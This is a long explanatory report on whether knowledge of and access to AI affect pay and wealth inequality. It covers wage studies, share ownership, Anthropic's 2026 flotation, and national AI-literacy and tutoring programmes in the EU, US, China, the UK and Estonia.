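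Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. But it relied on Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded, and nobody checked whether the results worked afterward. Experienced users may also state their goals more clearly, which could make their conversations look more successful.

A bigger problem is that people chose when to sign up and whether to stay. Suppose 100 people join, and half of them succeed in 60 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 40 per cent. Newcomers then succeed 50 per cent of the time on average. If half of the less successful group give up within six months, those who remain succeed 53 per cent of the time, a 3-point advantage over newcomers even though nobody's skill has changed. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, but to solve them it would have to follow the same users from their first day, including those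 who leave.

In Anthropic's later survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 57 per cent said AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who handed whole tasks to AI were the most optimistic about their pay. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Their answers were also hopes and impressions, which can be checked against pay records.

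### Whether the gains reach pay

*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) points out that the well-known experiments observed tasks for weeks or months, not whole careers. A worker who writes better reports for three months may get a raise the next year or only be assigned more reports.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is the best evidence on whether knowing more about AI raises earnings. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how the pay of chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out. If users' pay rose from $50,000 to $53,000 and non-users' pay from $46,000 to $48,760, the estimated effect of using chatbots would be zero, because both groups' pay rose by 6 per cent, even though users still earned more.

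The records showed that two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings above 2 per cent. The result was the same for daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and people whose employers gave them both chatbots and training. There was no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations, including marketing and software development, where employers can more easily pay individuals for good work.

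About 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other work, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. Most people saved little time. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3 per cent of working time. If employers passed on a third of that as higher pay, the typical user would earn 1 per cent more. The later estimates can't rule out an increase that small.

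Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation, particularly into IT support and office work. The earnings of the users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This fits Autor's argument that AI can help people into work that used to require more training. But people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the workers in the comparison group hadn't moved. A fairer comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using a chatbot. Some people may also have started using chatbots because they had a new job to learn.

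The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. American data run to June 2026 but show only people's occupations, not whether they use AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, before and after November 2022.

Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling raised pay in the occupations most exposed to AI by about 7.5 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. After the release, that return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations. For two workers in the same exposed occupation whose schooling differs by four years, the pay gap would fall from about 35 per cent to about 32.

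Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by dividing what workers know into knowledge that can be written down, which is mostly what schools teach, and judgement that comes from practice. AI supplies the written kind. If one worker has 12 units of it and another has 10, the first has 20 per cent more. If AI gives both 5 more units, they have 17 and 15, and the first has only 13 per cent more, so her schooling gives her less of an advantage.

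The value of an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with three years' experience, didn't clearly change for those with fifteen, and fell by 0.12 for those with twenty-five. The proposed explanation is that judgement becomes more useful when written knowledge is plentiful, while routines that older workers learned with older tools lose value. Together, the yearly changes amount to a gain of nearly 3 per cent for a worker with 18 years' experience relative to a beginner in the same occupation. Beginners gained most from AI in the experiments on skill compression, but these figures suggest that their pay didn't catch up.

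The timing supports AI as the cause. No similar change appeared at the start of the pandemic, and leaving out the technology sector made little difference. But the survey covers only people with jobs. If companies became choosier about which beginners they hired, the figures could change without any individual's pay changing.

Graduates' wage advantage has also shrunk across the American economy. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes a paper in which the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, after four decades of growth. If these are logarithms, as is usual, graduates earned about 87 per cent more than other workers in 2022 and about 78 per cent more in 2026. Wage growth slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, which employ many graduates. This paper uses the same wage survey as the one by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, so the two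 don't independently confirm each other.

These studies measure schooling and experience, not knowledge of AI. Estimates of what employers pay for AI skills vary widely. Smith (2026) reports two that appeared within a week of each other. The consultancy PwC estimated a 62 per cent pay premium for jobs that ask for AI skills by name. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, found that real wages after 2023 grew about 6.7 per cent more slowly in occupations where people use AI most.

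Both figures could be right, because they describe different people. Only some jobs ask for AI skills by name, and the employers who advertise them may also want more experience or pay better in general. Treating the 62 per cent as what a worker would gain by learning to use AI therefore repeats the mistake about computers and pencils. Apollo's figure covers everyone in an occupation, including those whose expertise AI has made less scarce.

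Employers may also treat AI skills as a basic requirement. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* describes a 2026 report by Payscale, a company that collects pay data. More than 60 per cent of the employers Payscale surveyed had changed their job adverts to ask for AI skills, but many of them didn't pay extra. At those employers, AI skills could help someone get a job without raising their salary.

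### Reliable answers and difficult choices

Most of the experiments fit the rule in *Verified, not generated* that AI narrows gaps where its output is reliable and widens them where people must choose what to accept.

| People | Help from AI | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agents | Suggested replies | 30–34% more issues resolved per hour | Little change |
| Consultants | Tasks that AI did well | Quality up about 43% | Quality up about 17% |
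| Argentine adults, by education | One business problem | Scores up 1.24 standard deviations | Scores up 0.83 |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Open-ended business advice | Performance down about 8% | Performance up about 15% |

AI can narrow or widen the gap between workers, depending on how reliable it is. Suppose one worker gets 80 per cent of cases right without AI and another gets 50 per cent. If AI gets 90 per cent right and both workers accept everything it produces, they both reach 90 per cent and the gap disappears. Now suppose the cases are harder and AI gets only 40 per cent right. The first worker recognises the good answers and does the remaining cases herself at her usual rate, so she gets 88 per cent right. The second can't tell good answers from bad, accepts them all and gets 40 per cent. The gap grows from 30 points to 48, and the weaker worker would have done better without AI.

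As AI becomes more reliable, fewer tasks will require a person to judge its work. That should narrow the gaps in people's performance on those tasks, but employers will tend to pay for work that still requires a person, which is more likely to involve difficult choices. AI could therefore shrink the differences in performance on every task in an experiment and still leave a large difference in pay between people who can judge its work and people who can't.

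The startup experiment fits this rule less well, because founders had to make many choices, yet those with a technical background or a head start didn't gain more from the training. The founders apparently lacked information about what was possible, and examples could supply it in a few hours. Such knowledge is easy to pass on, so it may not give anyone a lasting advantage. Once most companies reorganise in the same way, competition should lower prices and reduce the extra revenue.

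Knowledge of the subject takes longer to acquire, and AI seems to make it more useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in the Claude Code sessions described earlier, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. An accountant who knows which figures a regulator will question can give an agent a long, precise job, while someone who knows more about AI than about accounting has to stop and ask what the figures mean.

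There is much less evidence that knowing how a language model works raises earnings. In the startup experiment, companies learned where to use AI. The students' results depended on how well they used and checked ChatGPT, and the wage studies recorded either AI use or occupation. Knowing that a chatbot can produce fluent but false statements should help people check its answers, but none of these researchers measured whether that knowledge raised pay.

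The gains also depend on whether users work for themselves or for an employer. A founder who finds a profitable use for AI gets a share of the extra revenue, while an employee has to persuade an employer to raise their pay. At the end of 2024, even Danish workers who used chatbots every day were not earning measurably more as a result.

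## Who owns the gains from AI

A company that saves money by using AI can raise its workers' pay, cut its prices, or keep the savings as profit for its owners. Investors who expect higher profits also bid up the company's share price, so owners can benefit years before the profits arrive.

### How unevenly Americans own shares

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates every quarter how the country's wealth is divided. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives most of these figures for the second quarter of 2026. The bottom half's holding of shares is for the first quarter and comes from FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

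| Households | Share of all wealth | Share of company shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | About 51% |
| Richest 10% (including the top 1%) | 68.9% | Roughly 90% |
| Poorest 50% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The 90 per cent figure is rounded and refers to recent years. The top 1 per cent's share of wealth is the highest since the figures began in 1989.

There are about 137 million American households, so these proportions imply that the average household in the bottom half owns around $10,000 in shares and funds and a little over $60,000 in total wealth. The richest 0.1 per cent average $204 million in wealth, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and about $118 million of that is in shares and funds.

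The table leaves out shares held in workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans, which spread ownership somewhat further. Only 19.0 per cent of American families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*).

The bottom half's wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage has $20,000 of home equity, which a 10 per cent fall in house prices would wipe out. The bottom half held 3.5 per cent of the country's wealth in 1989 and less than 1 per cent after the housing crash of the late 2000s.

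Wealth is also unequal in Britain, though less so. In the official wealth survey for 2018 to 2020, the richest tenth of households held 43 per cent of wealth and the poorest half 9 per cent. Such surveys tend to miss some of the very rich, so the 43 per cent figure is probably too low. Rockall and colleagues found in the same survey that the best-paid employees had by far the most wealth and held a larger share of it in assets that AI could make more valuable, such as company shares and pensions invested in them.

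### How much of the growth came from AI

American household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, to $195.9 trillion. Shares, including those held through funds and pensions, accounted for $10.7 trillion (84 per cent) of the rise, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. An unknown part of that gain came from AI-related shares.

If AI companies accounted for half of the rise in share prices, they would have produced about 42 per cent of that quarter's growth in wealth. But there is no agreed list of AI companies. Microsoft, for example, sells both AI and spreadsheets, and would have grown without AI.

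It is even harder to tell which households gained from AI. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed divides national totals among households using a survey conducted every three years, and estimates the quarters in between. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the method assumes every group owns the same mix of shares. The method therefore can't show whether the richest 0.1 per cent hold more AI shares than the rest of the top 1 per cent.

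Even with the same mix, the gains would be very unequal. If households had shared the $10.7 trillion in proportion to their holdings of shares and funds, those in the top 1 per cent would have gained an average of about $4 million and those in the bottom half about $1,700. The actual gains were probably slightly less unequal, because some went to retirement accounts.

### Who can buy a stake, and when

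Founders own a company from the start and usually pay almost nothing for their shares. Early staff often receive shares, or the right to buy them cheaply, as part of their pay. Private investment funds then buy newly issued shares over several funding rounds. The money in these funds comes mainly from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families, so some workers own a small stake through their pensions without knowing it.

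Most other people have to wait until the company first sells shares on a stock exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO). American rules have long limited most sales of unlisted shares to institutions and "accredited investors". Individuals have usually qualified by earning more than $200,000 a year or having a net worth of more than $1 million, excluding their home. Since 2020 some people have also qualified by holding a professional licence in finance, but for most people the test is income or wealth, regardless of what they know about the company.

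This matters more when companies grow very large before they list. In March 2025 investors in a private funding round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. It listed 20 months later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. The share price rose somewhat less, because the company had issued new shares in the meantime.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so the buyers got about 5.4 per cent of it. Founders, staff and earlier investors kept nearly all the rest.

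Up to 20 per cent of the shares on sale in Anthropic's IPO were for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most about 1.1 per cent of the company.

People who didn't get shares in Anthropic's offering had to buy them at the market price from those who did. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

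Within a week the price had fallen below $83, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By 4 December it was roughly $120, about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

| When the buyer bought | Price paid | Result at the first close | Result when the price fell below $83 | Result on 4 December |
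|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the offering | $83 | 17% gain | Small loss | 45% gain |
| At the start of trading | $111.50 | 13% loss | Loss of more than 25% | 8% gain |
| At the first close | $97 | No change | Loss of more than 14% | 24% gain |

All of this happened in 15 days, so the table is weak evidence of who will do well in the long run. It does show how much a buyer's result depended on getting shares in the offering. Someone who knew just as much about AI but bought a few hours later could have paid a third more.

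Staff and early investors also usually agree not to sell for several months after a flotation, so much of their gain is unrealised and could shrink before they can sell. But investors from the March 2025 round would still have made a profit if the shares had lost nine-tenths of their flotation value.

### Losses for late and indirect owners

Many people will own part of Anthropic without choosing to, through index funds. These funds buy shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to each company's size, and many American retirement accounts hold them. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds to give more Americans a stake in the company over time.

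They could also lose money this way, as savers did in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reports that the index was slightly lower than that on 4 December. A saver who put $10,000 into a fund tracking the index at its peak would have had about $8,750 left by then.

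Shares in chip makers, which had gained from demand for AI computers, fell further. An index of them lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The index would have to rise by a third to recover.

A fall in a share's price can leave early buyers with a gain and late buyers with a loss. If a share rises from $10 to $100 and then drops to $75, someone who bought at $10 still has seven and a half times their money, while someone who bought at $100 has lost a quarter of theirs. People who learn about a boom because prices have already risen tend to be late buyers.

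American households are unusually exposed to such falls. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the height of the internet boom in early 2000. After the 2000 peak, the Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002 and didn't return to that peak until 2015.

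The rich would lose the most money in a crash in AI shares, because they own most of the shares. A crash could therefore narrow the wealth gap without making anyone else better off. Poorer households would lose little directly, but they could lose their wages if the crash led companies to cut jobs, and they have less savings to fall back on.

### How much financial knowledge explains

If knowledge helps people invest, those who know more could end up owning more. The best-known attempt to measure this is a model in *Optimal Financial Knowledge and Wealth Inequality* (Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell, 2014). The model deals with financial knowledge, such as how compound interest works and why owning shares in a single company is risky, rather than knowledge of AI.

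In the model, people start work at 25 knowing nothing about investing. They can keep their savings in a safe account that earns 2 per cent a year, or pay $750 a year to use more sophisticated investments. These earn 0 to 4 percentage points more on average, depending on how much the person knows. Learning costs money, and knowledge fades by 6 per cent a year. People's pay, medical bills and length of life are also uncertain.

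A simpler version with two periods shows how this affects wealth. People earn an income y when young and live on their wealth a when old. If everyone earns the same return, someone with twice the income ends up with twice the wealth. If people can also pay to raise their return, the best choice gives

a / y = y / (π × (2 + 1/β)²)

where π is the cost of raising the return by one unit and β is how much people value the future. Wealth per dollar of income now rises with income, so someone with twice the income ends up with four times the wealth. Better-paid people learn more because they have more savings on which to earn the higher return.

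Lusardi and colleagues conclude that financial knowledge accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of wealth inequality. The higher figure comes from a model of how much wealth the typical college graduate and the typical high-school dropout have at retirement, relative to income. With only differences in pay and medical costs, the graduate's ratio of wealth to income is about 0.9 times the dropout's. Adding other differences, mainly that graduates live longer and get pensions that replace less of their pay, raises this to about 1.8 times. Adding financial knowledge raises it to 2.45 times, close to the 2.41 in survey data. Knowledge therefore accounts for about 0.64 of the total rise of 1.57, or 40 per cent.

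The estimate by Lusardi and colleagues is about ordinary savers and leaves out the people who gain most from AI. It is based on data about white men and excludes business owners, so it can't explain a founder's fortune. The researchers also lacked data on the returns each education group earned, so they assumed the link between knowledge and returns, using a range similar to those in earlier studies.

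In one study, Americans who knew more about finance earned 1.3 percentage points a year more on their retirement accounts, after adjusting for risk. But another study found that adjusting for investment choices reduced the spread of wealth at retirement by only 8 per cent, after accounting for lifetime earnings.

### Knowledge or money

An extra return of 1.3 percentage points is worth $130 a year to someone with $10,000 invested and $13,000 a year to someone with $1 million. If both earn 6.3 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent for 30 years, each ends up with about 45 per cent more, which is an extra $19,000 for the first and $1.9 million for the second. Knowledge helps both in the same proportion, but it can't make up for having less to invest.

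Money also leads to knowledge, as in the model. *Age, gender, and financial literacy in Japan*, a study of 23,788 people, found that people with higher incomes and more financial assets knew more about finance. They may have become richer because they knew more, or learned more because they had money to manage.

Lotteries come closer to separating the two explanations, because they give people money without teaching them anything. *Windfall gains and stock market participation* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2021) found that, among Swedish lottery players who had owned no shares, winning $150,000 raised the probability of owning some by only 12 percentage points. Most winners still bought none, partly because they were pessimistic about returns. Lack of money is therefore only part of the reason people don't own shares, and information might persuade some of those who can afford them.

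### Does knowing about AI change what people buy?

No study seems to have tested people's knowledge of AI and then tracked their investments. Someone who understands AI may be more likely to buy AI shares, but that would make them richer only if those shares later rose more than other shares did.

Knowing an industry well may not be enough to invest in it successfully. In *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, Døskeland and Hvide (2011) examined ten years of share trading in Norway. People put more money than expected into companies in the industry where they worked, and these investments did worse than comparable ones. Overconfidence seemed the most likely explanation. People who work in AI could make the same mistake when they invest in AI companies.

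Knowledge of AI probably leads to ownership more reliably through a job that pays partly in shares than through investing, because an engineer with rare skills can take such a job without any savings. Zwick says that owners and top workers of companies that "came out of nowhere" are overtaking other rich people. But the engineer has to be hired, and has to choose a company that succeeds. Few people have skills that an AI developer will pay for in shares, and basic AI literacy wouldn't give them those skills.

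### Why wages and wealth can move in opposite directions

AI could make wages more equal but wealth less equal, according to an IMF paper by Rockall and colleagues that models the British economy from 2014 to 2048. The model starts from the finding that about 60 per cent of workers near the top of the income scale have jobs in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent near the bottom.

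In the model, workers in each occupation receive the part of its output that machines don't produce, and total output rises by 10.6 per cent. If the machines' share of one occupation's output rises from 40 to 50 per cent, pay there falls by about 8 per cent, because (0.5 / 0.6) × 1.106 is about 0.92. In an occupation where AI takes over no tasks, pay rises by 10.6 per cent. If the first occupation is better paid, the difference in wages shrinks.

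AI also increases demand for machines, software and other capital. In the model, people supply only a limited amount of additional capital, so the owners of existing capital earn a higher return. Highly paid workers own most of that capital. Suppose one worker's wage falls from $100,000 to $92,000 while her investment income rises from $50,000 to $80,000, and another worker with no investments gets a raise from $30,000 to $33,000. The first worker's wage falls from 3.3 to 2.8 times the second's, but her total income rises from 5.0 to 5.2 times his. If she saves some of the extra income, the wealth gap between them also grows.

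The table shows how inequality changes in each version of the model, using the Gini coefficient on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version of the model | Inequality of wages | Inequality of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980 to 2014 | Up 2.05 points | Up 6.89 points |
| AI replaces tasks | Down 1.73 | Up 7.18 |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | Down 0.22 | Up 7.16 |
| Companies choose how much AI to adopt | Down 3.91 | Up 13.67 |

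The fall in wage inequality almost disappears if AI also makes highly paid workers more valuable. Wealth inequality rises about as much from AI, which mostly replaces the tasks of highly paid workers, as from earlier automation, which mostly hurt low-paid workers. When companies can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more because replacing highly paid workers saves more money, and wealth inequality then rises nearly twice as much.

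The rise in wealth inequality therefore depends mainly on how much income shifts to capital and on who owns the capital. In the main version of their model, Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as automation had, and that only 10 per cent of households can invest in capital. The result could be quite different if more households came to own capital as AI spread. Wealth inequality would also rise less if savers supplied much more capital, because returns would then rise less.

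In the model, nobody loses their job or changes occupation, and AI creates no new kinds of work. Job losses could remove the benefit to wage equality. *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, a study by the Irish research institute ESRI and Ireland's Department of Finance, allowed for job losses and found that income inequality was likely to rise in every scenario in which companies adopt AI.

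Recent American figures somewhat resemble the IMF result. Graduates' wage advantage has shrunk since 2022, while the top 1 per cent's share of wealth rose from 31.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (reported by CBS News) to 32.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. But high interest rates also held back house prices, which matter more to middle-class families than to the very rich, so AI can't explain all of the widening gap in wealth.

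## Teaching people about AI and giving them access

Governments that worry about unequal knowledge of AI can teach people about it, pay for better tools, or do both. Several have started national programmes since 2025. Most are too new to show whether people learn anything, and the figures published so far are mainly counts of sign-ups.

### The main programmes

Only the European Union legally requires employers in general to teach staff about AI, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The requirement is in Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since February 2025 it has applied to organisations that develop AI systems or use them at work. At first, these organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy.

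In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing organisations' duty on AI literacy and leaving it to governments to encourage training. The European Parliament objected, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and a weaker duty took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

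The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *AI literacy* that the legal duty to ensure staff understand AI applies to organisations of every size and extends to contractors, but doesn't require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. A small firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters could probably comply with a short guide and a talk. The regulator recommends keeping records, because an employer whose untrained staff cause harm may have breached its duty of care.

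The Article 4 duty applies only where organisations use AI, so it does least for people who are furthest behind. In 2025, 20 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI, ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to Interface. Large companies use it more (55 per cent), so the duty covers a larger share of workers than of companies. But it does not cover people who are retired, unemployed or working for a company that doesn't use AI.

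American measures are mostly voluntary. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on AI education for young people, which set up a White House task force and a national competition. The competition now has its first champions, including a teacher from North Carolina, according to the National Science Foundation. In August 2025 the Labor Department encouraged local job-training agencies to spend existing federal money on AI skills.

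The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) followed this in February 2026 with an AI Literacy Framework, which it describes as voluntary guidance. The framework defines AI literacy as the ability to use and evaluate AI, mainly generative AI, responsibly, according to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). Its five areas are how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to judge its output and how to use it responsibly. The framework helps people design courses but doesn't fund them.

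NSF's AI-Ready America will fund a "coordination hub" in each state and territory to help people find courses, help small businesses adopt AI and organise training. NSF expects to give each hub $1 million a year for three years, with a possible fourth. NJIT's *TechAccess* gives the programme's expected cost as $168 million to $224 million, which matches 56 hubs running for three or four years. Applications for the first ten hubs closed in July 2026, and the later rounds close in January and July 2027, so most states won't have a hub before 2027.

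56 hubs would cost about 16 cents a person each year across a population of about 340 million. Every hub gets the same amount, or about $1.70 a person in Wyoming and less than 3 cents in California. With so little money, the hubs can direct people to training but can't provide much of it.

In May, four government bodies issued China's plan for 2026, which made AI literacy one of its six areas for the first time. 颜 and 胡 list three tasks in this area, which are using AI in education, training AI specialists and spreading AI applications. China had already told schools in 2025 to teach AI, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils that autumn, according to Interface. The government also wants more than 90 per cent of people to use new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2030. About 43 per cent of the population used generative AI by December 2025, but only 12.5 per cent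 of adults in the national survey said they understood AI fairly or very well.

The United Kingdom has the most ambitious target for adults among these countries. It aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, with help from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A free website offers short courses written by industry, the government checks them against a national benchmark, and people who finish get a digital badge to show employers. Finland's older course, *Elements of AI*, has taught the basic concepts free online since 2018 and has had more than two million enrolments worldwide. It aimed to reach 1 per cent of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people.

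### Estonia's national school scheme

Estonia has gone furthest in combining teaching with access. Its AI Leap programme is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. Between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The organisers feared that good students would use these tools to get ahead while weaker ones let AI do their thinking.

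AI Leap therefore gives upper secondary students a different version of ChatGPT, built by OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. If a student asks about the chemistry of metals, it may ask for an example of a metal reacting, as Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports. Estonian psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting students to find their own mistakes, and the team adjusts the app when it doesn't meet them.

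Estonian teachers got premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts and training from August 2025. Under the original plan in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), students would start that September, but schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. Students got the app in late January 2026. By March, about 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated an account. Just under half of those used it each week, or a little under a fifth of the 20,000. The app had been available for only two months, but these students already had chatbots that gave them answers immediately.

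AI Leap's pilot year cost €4 million, or about €160 for each student and teacher. The education ministry and private companies split the cost equally. AI Leap aims to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years, according to Euronews (2026). Eurydice reported in November 2026 that the program had expanded across general and vocational education.

Even a national scheme can reach schools unevenly. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes interviews that a student in one such scheme held with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools in spring 2026. The student was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this was.

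AI Leap also commissioned an independent risk analysis from the University of Tartu's ethics centre. Its main conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals determine how schools use it, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026). The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial to test whether students learn more with the app. OpenAI has an interest in the result, so it matters that the universities can publish whatever they find.

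### Why people don't use chatbots

Training is based on the assumption that people would use AI if they knew how. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked 2,502 American adults who didn't use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons for not using them applied.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
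| Worried about personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Non-users could give more than one major reason for not using chatbots. About 15 per cent of all adults, or some 40 million people, are non-users who gave not knowing how as a major reason. They are a large audience for training, but a minority of non-users, who make up about half of adults. Among non-users, 67 per cent thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot within the next year, and only about 5 per cent thought it very or extremely likely.

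People can lack interest in chatbots because they know little about them. In the same survey, 13 per cent of adults had heard nothing about chatbots. If none of them used one, they made up about a quarter of non-users. Others may have tried an early chatbot, found it useless and not tried again. But some people have good reasons not to be interested, such as a retired person with few letters to write.

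In an earlier part of their research on Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard told a randomly chosen group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their job tasks. The information changed what workers believed and what they planned to do, but had little effect on whether they used ChatGPT. Many workers said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first. So people who could use AI at work may face different obstacles from the wider public, and practical help could matter more to them than a message about AI's benefits.

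Privacy worries are harder for a course to address, because someone who worries about what a company will do with their medical questions may worry more after learning how the company stores them. Estonia responded by promising that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on students' conversations, which reassures a worried person more than an explanation would.

### What training achieves

There are few trials of AI training, and the best results come from teaching people where to use AI. Seeing how other companies used AI helped startups find more uses of their own, and a short roadmap seemed to help students more than extra hours of practice. Danish workers whose employers gave them both chatbots and training did not quickly earn more than others.

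Training can also make people trust AI too much. In the 2023 study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of those with AI also got a short lesson on how to prompt it. On the tasks that suited AI, the lesson helped slightly, and AI raised quality by 42.5 per cent with it and 38 per cent without it. On the task beyond the AI's ability, about 84 per cent of the consultants who worked alone got the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those with AI and 60 per cent of those with AI and the lesson. The study included only one such task, and the model is now several generations old. But a course that teaches prompting without teaching people to check the answers could do similar harm.

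Courses that people choose to take tend to attract those who already have an advantage. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) studied 68 free online courses from Harvard and MIT. American participants tended to live in richer and better educated neighbourhoods than the average American, and among those who registered, people with more resources were more likely to earn a certificate. Few people finish such courses. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that about 3 per cent of participants in Harvard's and MIT's courses completed them in 2017–18, compared with about 46 per cent of those who had paid for a certificate.

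These courses were mostly at university level, so beginners' courses on AI may do better. *Elements of AI* needs no mathematics beyond school level, and the British courses are short. But the number of people who learned the basics could be much lower than the two million enrolments.

A badge shows only that someone finished a course. Interface recommends holding off on certificates for AI literacy at work until there is a validated test, since certificates could turn into box-ticking and encourage untested courses. It suggests three levels of training. All staff would learn what AI is and what can go wrong, people who use AI in their jobs would learn to check its output, and people overseeing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would learn when to overrule them. Only the last group would need a documented assessment of their competence.

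### AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 tested what happens when an institution gives everyone the same AI, and they had very different results. The tutors teach subjects other than AI, so the trials didn't measure AI literacy.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. That gain would move an average pupil ahead of about 60 per cent of their peers. Stronger pupils gained most, so the gap within classes grew. The gains could still narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries, where pupils have more teachers and books.

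*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well the tutor teaches, but better evidence about the effect of making one available. If a tenth of students used a tutor and each gained 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain would be only 0.03, too small for most trials to detect.

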